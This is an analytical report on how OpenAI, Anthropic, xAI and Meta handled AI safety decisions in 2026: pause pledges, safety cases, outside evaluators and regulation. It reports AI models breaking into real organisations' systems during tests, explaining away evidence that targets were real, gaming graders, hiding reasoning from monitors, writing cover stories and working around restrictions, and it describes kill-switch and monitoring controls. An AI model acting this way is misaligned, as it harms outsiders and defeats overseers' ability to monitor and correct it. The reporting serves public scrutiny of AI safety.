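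OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which include tamper-proof records of agents' activity, thorough attempts to break the test environments, and alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by the public.

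Within six weeks, at least part of this had become a condition of doing research at OpenAI. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company announced on 9 November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. Each job receives an identification number, and before the model generates anything, the software running it checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If someone stops the job, Control Room denies all further requests, and the model stops generating within 35 seconds. Control Room also denies all requests if it fails.

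The designers put the check where the model runs because researchers' own code is scattered and changes constantly. This way, a researcher in a hurry can't remove the check by editing her program. The Insider reports that OpenAI also continuously looks for models running outside the system. These measures make the requirement hard to evade, but they don't ensure that the safety cases are good. An approver with 50 safety cases to read before Friday will approve a weak one as readily as a strong one.

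### Robinson's case against the launch culture

In early October, just after resigning from OpenAI, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Probably few people outside the executive ranks had seen more of how OpenAI prepared its releases.

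Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson as saying that the moment calls for humility, which does not come naturally to people "who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". He argues that such people assume they can solve problems as they arise, so they release a system, see what goes wrong and strengthen the safeguards, and then it is time for the next launch. He thinks this sprint from launch to launch keeps the company from taking enough care. He says "the time for trial and error is over" because advanced AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

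He wants AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields. He also thinks that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

OpenAI releases systems and improves them as it learns, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Its *Safety at every step* says that the company uses real-world feedback to make its AI safer. There is a good case for this, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of, and a company that keeps a model to itself will find some of its faults only later, perhaps in a more powerful successor. For example, early release to a small group could reveal with little harm that a speech recognition system fails on a regional accent.

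The disagreement is about how bad the first serious failure is likely to be. Learning from mistakes works when they are small and someone can undo them. Robinson doubts that this will be true of systems more capable than their developers. Aviation, one of the industries he admires, also learned a great deal from crashes. But a manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before an airliner carries passengers, and independent investigators examine the crashes. OpenAI has mostly judged its own readiness and investigated its own incidents.

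The July attack weakens OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, because the agents were still in testing. Iterative deployment governs when the public can use a model, so it offers no protection from a model that does harm before release. Robinson's description of the wider habit of fixing things after they break also matches much of what OpenAI did in 2026. The company extended its monitoring after the July attack and cut its training environments off from the internet after the September escape.

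OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". By October it had acted on this, with two pauses and a withheld model, and it was working more with outside evaluators. But the reply covers only the company's restraint since July, while Robinson's complaint covers more than three years of launches.

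Robinson's essay describes a general level of care, and he wrote it after deciding to leave. A record of executives pushing through a launch over a specialist's written objection would be stronger evidence. Still, Robinson had helped write the rules and put his name to his account, which agrees with what the two employees told the Times.

The company also lost his knowledge when he left. Mint reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had already left and that the company had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were only ordinary enforcement or also made others more careful about whom they talk to, including colleagues.

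### New releases and proposed limits

OpenAI kept releasing models after it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use, and on 23 November it released a version of Sol for everyday conversation. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that the company had adopted specific safety measures but had not generally halted releases.

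OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage from training to public release. IT之家 reports that the company expected that requiring stronger evidence of safe behaviour would slow its releases. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that a spokesperson said much the same about the company's new requirements.

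By then OpenAI's leaders were also asking for limits that would bind their rivals. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. He wanted to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n pieces that actually come next, its perplexity is

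(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the next four pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely options each time. A better model would have a lower perplexity.

Developers could apply a limit on perplexity early, because they can measure it during the first stage of training, before the model has learned any particular job. But Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several problems that Pachocki conceded. Labs test on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible figure. And teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

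That last problem matters for OpenAI because its researchers objected to how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved while pursuing a task, and perplexity does not measure behaviour. A shared limit of this kind might slow the arrival of more capable models, but OpenAI would still need its own tests and people with the authority to act on them. Pachocki also suggested using other measurements. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it.

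On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that they did so a few hours after Anthropic announced a delay to its next flagship model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they reasoned that OpenAI's pauses had hurt it competitively and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind.

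OpenAI's executives set deadlines partly because of what their rivals might release. If every lab had to meet the same requirement, delaying a release would put a lab at less of a disadvantage. A company can also use this argument as an excuse, calling for common rules indefinitely while doing no more than its competitors do. OpenAI had at least paused twice before anyone else agreed to join it.

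### Could safety staff stop a release before July?

OpenAI's safety specialists may have had little authority until the attack on Hugging Face gave them some. Alternatively, failing the company's internal tests may always have been enough to stop a release, and GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved because it failed them.

The emails are the best evidence that specialists lacked authority, and the timing of OpenAI's later decisions also supports this. The company first paused training after the July attack and paused it again after the September escape. It announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after the escape.

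But in the August announcement, OpenAI also cited evidence from its own assessment that Astra might be at the Critical level. Under the Preparedness Framework, such a finding required safeguards during development whether or not anything had gone wrong. The assessment and the attack came within weeks of each other, so we can't tell which prompted the executives to act, or whether either would have been enough alone.

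OpenAI had also delayed a model for safety reasons before the attack. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the company wanted more time for safety tests, and it was released the following month. This is some evidence that safety work could delay a launch at that time, but not strong evidence. The delay was short, and OpenAI had a special reason for caution because it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

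The two readings may also concern different decisions. The employees were worried about how OpenAI monitored models during tests, while Jain's team was judging whether a finished model was fit for customers. A company can be strict about the models it sells while being careless with models in its own laboratory. The Preparedness Framework encouraged this to some extent, because below the Critical level it required safeguards only before release. This explanation seems to fit the events of 2026 better than a general lack of authority. It fits the reports from 2024 and 2025 less well, since they describe rushed testing before releases. Even testers with full authority to stop a launch may not find a reason to do so in a few days.

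The most useful evidence would be a dated list of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and how OpenAI's leaders responded to each. If leaders often rejected or weakened its advice before July but rarely did so afterwards, the specialists gained their authority because of the attack. If leaders had accepted inconvenient advice throughout, the test results were already influencing their decisions. The list would also need to include concerns that never reached the group, because staff may not raise concerns if they expect to be overruled.

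OpenAI could also give the models it released before July the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. If GPT-5.6 took unauthorised actions about as often as GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI raised its standard after the attack. If GPT-6.1 Astra did much worse than earlier models, the old standard might have stopped it too. Running the same tests on GPT-6.2 Astra would show whether OpenAI fixed the fault in those seven weeks or lowered its standard.

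Without those records, the next good test of a specialist's authority will come when nothing has gone wrong for six months and a rival is about to launch. If she can still hold back a model then, her authority no longer depends on a recent incident.

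## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and its 2026 safety halts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a written rule to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it made that rule depend on its lead over competitors. Over the next ten months it still halted tests, froze parts of its training work and delayed new models. Anthropic did not give the rule as a reason in its published accounts of the spring and summer halts.

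### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible...* (2024), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the statement, and a commenter identifies the Responsible Scaling Policy as the result.

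Under its safety framework, Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities and matched each level of ability with a set of protections. For example, OODA Loop's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes a threshold for models that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would start adding security protections before releasing the model. If the company could not provide adequate safeguards, it was supposed to pause. As with an error budget, the conditions for a delay were set before anyone knew which launch they would affect.

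Version 3.0 dropped the requirement to guarantee safety in advance. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relays a TIME report, Anthropic now promises to be more transparent about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant.

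Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and the first could make any delay short. Suppose it leads a rival by three months, finds a serious risk and stops. If the rival continues at the same speed, it catches up after three months and Anthropic's duty to delay ends, even if nobody has dealt with the risk. A company in second place has no duty to delay. If every lab adopted this rule and they agreed on who was ahead, at most one would have to stop at any time, but none would have to stop if each thought a rival was ahead.

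Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because it could not make unilateral commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller argument that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

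Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, listed the new policy among his reasons for doubting what the company stands for. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, describes Calvin's exchange with Amodei in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying Mythos, one of the company's most capable models, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that a company racing to the top also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei says the race to the top still works from second place, though less powerfully.

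The argument against pausing alone is strongest for dangers that any lab could cause, since a pause at Anthropic does little to reduce them if its rivals carry on. It is weaker for harm done by Anthropic's own models, because a competitor's progress does not make it any safer to run a model that might break into a hospital's computers.

Anthropic now relies more on dated public goals, which it publishes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and hopes will be a "forcing function" that gets departments to work together. Its record by 19 October was mixed. It had finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards more than two months early, and the system matched or beat the best human attacker in all 24 comparisons. But Anthropic had moved one security project from May to September to free resources for other hardening work. It had also retired its goal for alignment, meaning that models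 behave as their developers intend, while it considered which goals would work best. These decisions may have been sensible, but if Anthropic misses a goal it can publish an explanation and carry on, whereas the old rule required it to stop.

### Break-ins during safety tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incident dated from April.

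The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, provided the test environments. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in the public versions, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full abilities.

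Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained login details and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. It had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

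Anthropic's explanation changed within about a month. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, also acknowledged two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain that case. Calvin says Anthropic also told Congress that the July incidents were best understood as resulting from the misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back.

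### Halts before and after July

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It paused the internal evaluations briefly and the external ones for longer, but both were running again by 31 August. The company also paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which contain the tasks that models train on. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until a person could review them or better monitoring software was ready.

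Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. During the halt it built software that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to tell models which systems they may attack. Anthropic therefore used the halt to address the faults it had found, though it has not shown how often the new measures work.

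These halts followed incidents, as OpenAI's had, but Anthropic had also interrupted its work twice earlier in the year because of problems it found through its own monitoring. In February, staff noticed that during training Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. The model was learning to please a grader, so Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training environments before continuing.

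In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. New environments were arriving faster than staff could check them. It had also discovered that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after they were fixed.

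The April freeze is the best evidence in this case that expertise can produce restraint. Monitoring staff had more warnings than they could handle, so Anthropic stopped adding environments while they rebuilt the system. This was months before the company discovered the break-ins. But the account comes only from Anthropic, which published it when it had good reason to want to look careful.

The new checks still depended on human reviewers, who sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. This kept flawed environments in use for longer. XTech's developers had dismissed warnings about passwords in much the same way.

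Anthropic also tested whether training on flawed environments makes models more dangerous. It trained a model on 80 environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several public models misbehaved less. The result supports removing such environments, but it cannot show how much harm the April freeze prevented, because a normal training run would also include many sound environments.

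### What 150 product engineers could add

Also in early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic says the effort began more than three months before it discovered the July incidents, and that most teams had met the effort's requirements by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead presents the engineers' move as part of the response to those incidents.

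Much of this work meant changing a large number of existing systems. A security specialist, who probably knows more about attackers than a product engineer does, can decide that internal services should verify each other's identity before they communicate. Someone then has to make that change in every service without breaking it, and the engineers who built a service usually know best what depends on it. On the American software team, for example, the lead engineer knew the history of the server with the exposed key, and the security expert did not.

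The move also gave security work priority. Specialists did not have to persuade each product team to fit security in between features, because the company had paused work on most features. Every team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, so even an engineer who disliked security had a reason to finish it properly.

Anthropic has not published how much other work it gave up for the effort. If each engineer spent two to three months on it, the company lost about 25 to 37 engineer-years of product work, not counting the researchers' time. Specialists would also have had to explain the tasks and check the results, leaving them less time for problems that only they could solve. Some engineers will have made mistakes in unfamiliar security code. When the engineers returned to their products, the specialists presumably had more defences to maintain, although the engineers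 may have taken useful habits back to their teams.

Extra engineers also could not make up for a gap in the plan. Anthropic says the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the July incidents occurred. Better security on the company's own systems would not have closed a connection in Irregular's. Someone first had to recognise that a test environment could endanger outsiders. Companies need specialists to make this kind of judgement, and Anthropic's specialists had not made it in time.

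### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

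Two of the three steps in his plan required agreement among companies or governments. Anthropic committed immediately to the remaining one, letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

By 15 October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise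 these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the evaluators' work.

These terms don't let the evaluators stop a training run or a launch, but the evaluators can publish, which responsible AI staff usually cannot do. A manager can ignore a colleague's report more easily than one that customers, regulators and investors have read.

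Only METR has this arrangement so far. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's analysis of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It reportedly sought significant control over what they could publish at first, but later became more open in negotiations. METR takes no payment, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the labs give it free access to their models. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

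Capacity is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. At five minutes each, the 141,006 test runs in the July review would take six people working 40 hours a week about 49 weeks to read. The evaluators can use AI to search the records, but then they have to rely on the search being accurate.

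Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a separate study, in which METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research.

METR was able to publish this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work: "We redacted a lot". He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have helped other developers go faster. He may be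 right on both points, but readers can't check METR's reasoning without those details.

Most of the period that METR studied came before Amodei's essay, so the result does not show that Anthropic ignored his advice. The result may matter more for the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said the company would publish its own assessment of where it stood.

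### Delayed training and new shareholders

In October Anthropic disclosed in its stock market listing documents that it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by more than a month for a new model to protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. In late November a spokesperson mentioned to Mills that Anthropic had delayed pre-training for security, and said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

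Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* puts the proceeds at $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next model from November to January. This delay appears to be separate from the one in the filing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident had prompted it and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with the progress, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*.

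Both delays were at least partly meant to protect the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Weights could be dangerous if stolen, and they are among Anthropic's most valuable property, so safety staff and shareholders both want to protect them. The January delay was also meant to improve alignment, and investors may have less patience with that. If the work prevents harm to people who never use Claude, the company bears the cost but most of the benefit goes to outsiders.

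Shareholders who bought into Anthropic for rapid growth may press it not to delay a model, while others may press for caution because they worry more about lawsuits after a break-in. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose alongside financial returns, but this legal form does not settle which should prevail when the two conflict. Researchers and other employees at the leading labs told Mills that they feared executives would put profit first. The article does not say how many of them worked at Anthropic.

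The filing for the listing also revealed the first pre-training delay and described test incidents that Hindustan Times says Anthropic had not previously disclosed. In one, a model working on an impossible task found a stored password and gained administrator access to an outside system.

The January delay shows that Anthropic was willing to announce unwelcome news soon after listing. But investors had read the warnings before they bought shares, and the company had just raised a lot of money, so the delay is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a similar request after several quarters of disappointing revenue.

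### Rivalry and expertise

Competition weakened Anthropic's written commitment. The new rule explicitly mentions competitors, and the company said it made the change because it could not bind itself alone. In-house expertise better explains the February rollback and the April freeze, when staff found faults in training and the company gave them time to deal with the problems.

The July halts also depended on a competitor's disclosure. Anthropic had records of the earliest break-in from April but did not search for such cases until OpenAI disclosed its own. Once specialists looked, they could recognise the problem within a day. Companies that publish their failures can therefore make their rivals more careful, even while competition pushes them all to move faster.

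Anthropic's behaviour so far fits two explanations for why it held back so often in 2026. Its executives may have taken specialists' advice seriously, whatever the policy required, or the company may have been far enough ahead to accept the delays. Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic held back because of its lead, it will do so less once a rival overtakes it, as the new policy allows.

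Amodei's proposals for legislation also offer some evidence of his reasons. Under the framework in his November essay, companies would have to assess risks before training new frontier models, and regulators could block training they considered too dangerous. Every developer would then face a limit somewhat like the one Anthropic removed from its own policy, which fits his claim that the difficulty lies in acting alone. But Calvin says that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress earlier set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model and would have overridden significant parts of state law. If Anthropic supported a bill that could actually stop its own training, that would be stronger evidence of his reasons than the essay is.

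## Safety staff, company promises and outside pressure across the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic both employ safety specialists, so the question there is how much authority the specialists have. Former employees of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, said in February 2026 that the company was doing hardly any safety work. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that a separate safety department would be pointless.

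### xAI and the case against safety departments

Hayden Field reported former employees' allegations about safety at xAI in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (The Verge, 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026). Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by then. One former employee told Field that xAI had let its safety team go and hardly reviewed its models, apart from basic filters for content such as child sexual abuse material. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. Another said that engineers put changes straight into the public product, for a long time without human review. He thought Musk saw safety as a kind of censorship.

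Neither man gave his name, and both complained that xAI was only catching up with its rivals, so they may have been biased against it. But Musk himself had posted a chart of the company's new structure, and it showed no safety team. He did not dispute this when he answered Mowshowitz on X. He wrote that safety was everyone's job and "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, yet made the safest car and the safest rocket. He did not address the claim that nobody had been reviewing changes.

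Musk has a point about departments with no power. Responsible AI staff at other companies have spent much of their time trying to persuade product teams that were free to ignore them, and software developers often leave security to whoever has the security role. A weak department can therefore do harm if it gives everyone else an excuse to neglect the work, but a company could solve that problem by giving the department some power. In the group that Poller and colleagues followed, everyone was responsible for security, but nobody had the job of arguing for it. Anthropic did move product engineers to security in 2026, but it also paused most new features to make room for the work.

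Musk's deadlines make shared responsibility for safety harder. He said on the podcast that he aims to be late only half the time. On such a schedule, an engineer who spends an extra day testing for harm may be the one who makes the team late. A safety specialist would have less to lose by asking for that day.

Mowshowitz disputes the comparison with Musk's other companies. He says Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance, though he gives no source. Tesla's team is a poor counterexample because such teams mostly protect workers, not drivers, but SpaceX's teams would be a good one. Even if Musk were right about both companies, SpaceX needs NASA's approval before it flies the agency's astronauts, and no customer or regulator has a similar veto over Grok.

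Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, says in a lawsuit that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim claims that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions. Kim says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX, which now owns it, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

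These are one side's claims in a dispute over money. They are also hard to reconcile with the account of the former employee who blamed Musk, although the two could both be true if Musk wanted tests for dangerous abilities but fewer restrictions on content. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Ba led both research and safety. If Kim is right, safety staff at xAI lacked power, but only because the executive above them, who also had research to deliver, refused to act on their advice.

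Fortune reported in July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading labs usually publish with a new model. The company said it had tested the model but gave no details. Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* describes how non-consensual sexual images, many made with Grok, later spread widely on X. A safety department might have foreseen this. But xAI had chosen to promote adult content, so specialists who could only advise probably would not have prevented it.

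By July 2026, Musk was proposing that leading labs review each other's models before release, with government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Reviewers from a rival lab would have no interest in getting the model released, but they might gain from delaying it.

### Meta's delay of Muse

In September 2026, days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had already delayed a product on its own. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed Muse by several months for safety tests and security reviews. The article calls Muse a model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it a personal AI agent.

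In the full post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), Zuckerberg does not explain what was wrong with Muse, who asked for the delay or what Meta changed. We therefore can't tell whether specialists stopped the launch or whether Muse was late anyway and Meta cited safety as a more respectable reason. Zuckerberg was also arguing against an industry-wide slowdown, and the delay was his main example of a company acting responsibly without one.

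He argued that labs already have two good reasons to be careful. People won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, and a lab whose model causes harm faces "significant liability". The first gives labs a reason to fix faults that customers notice and dislike, but little reason to fix a model that serves its user well at someone else's expense, as GPT-6.1 Astra might have done by working around restrictions to finish a task. Liability could discourage harm to outsiders, but only if the victims can trace the harm to the model and the company can afford to pay.

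Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed a significant majority of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself, and that other labs could do the same. Economists can at least model whether such restraint by one company slows the others.

### What twelve companies promise in writing

Since an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies have published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions.

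Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could raise their scores substantially by adopting practices already in use elsewhere in the industry. The difference between the median and this combined best score was widest for governance, at 20% against 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to improve because companies can copy it from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

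Whether a specialist's warning has any effect depends largely on governance, which the researchers divided into decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic, the only company to describe such a post in detail, scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto.

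The scores measure only what companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. These limitations matter most for culture. A company can promise in its framework to protect employees who raise concerns, but that doesn't show whether anyone would risk raising them. The video game company with the security newsletter would probably have scored well on its written commitments. A lab can also do more than it has promised. Anthropic froze its training environments for a month in April 2026 without citing its framework as the reason.

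The standard is open to question. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the earlier proposal from which they took the criteria. The companies never agreed to be judged by these criteria, and an industry with a few years' experience would probably score badly against nuclear power. The results are also dated, because two months after the assessment Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned the top score with one that makes some delays depend on its lead over rivals. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

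### Staff who doubt their own models

Employees can put pressure on a lab by objecting, leaving or talking to reporters. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic talked to Mills. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their employers to stop training new models.

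The technical worry is that safety tests may stop working. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and the sources said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from monitors or wrote a misleading "cover story". One researcher said models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

This is decent evidence that the doubts were widespread enough to cause serious argument, but the article gives no figures for how many employees shared them. Some of the sources may also have been outside the companies, and people who were worried had more reason to talk. But Pachocki had described the same weakness in monitoring under his own name, and OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that at least one model had failed the company's own tests.

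One idea under discussion was to stop releasing the most powerful models and use them only inside the company. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes during testing, which is how OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding models might also weaken outside pressure, because customers, researchers and reporters cannot find faults in a model they never see.

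Employees have some bargaining power because labs compete to hire them. But they have no right to see what executives decided, and an employee who thinks he was dismissed in retaliation may have to sue, as Kim did.

### What governments can demand

Governments can compel a company to answer, at least in principle. The rules differ considerably in what they require and in what happens to a company that refuses.

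| Rule | Who can demand what | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | The state can require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it | Enforcement from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
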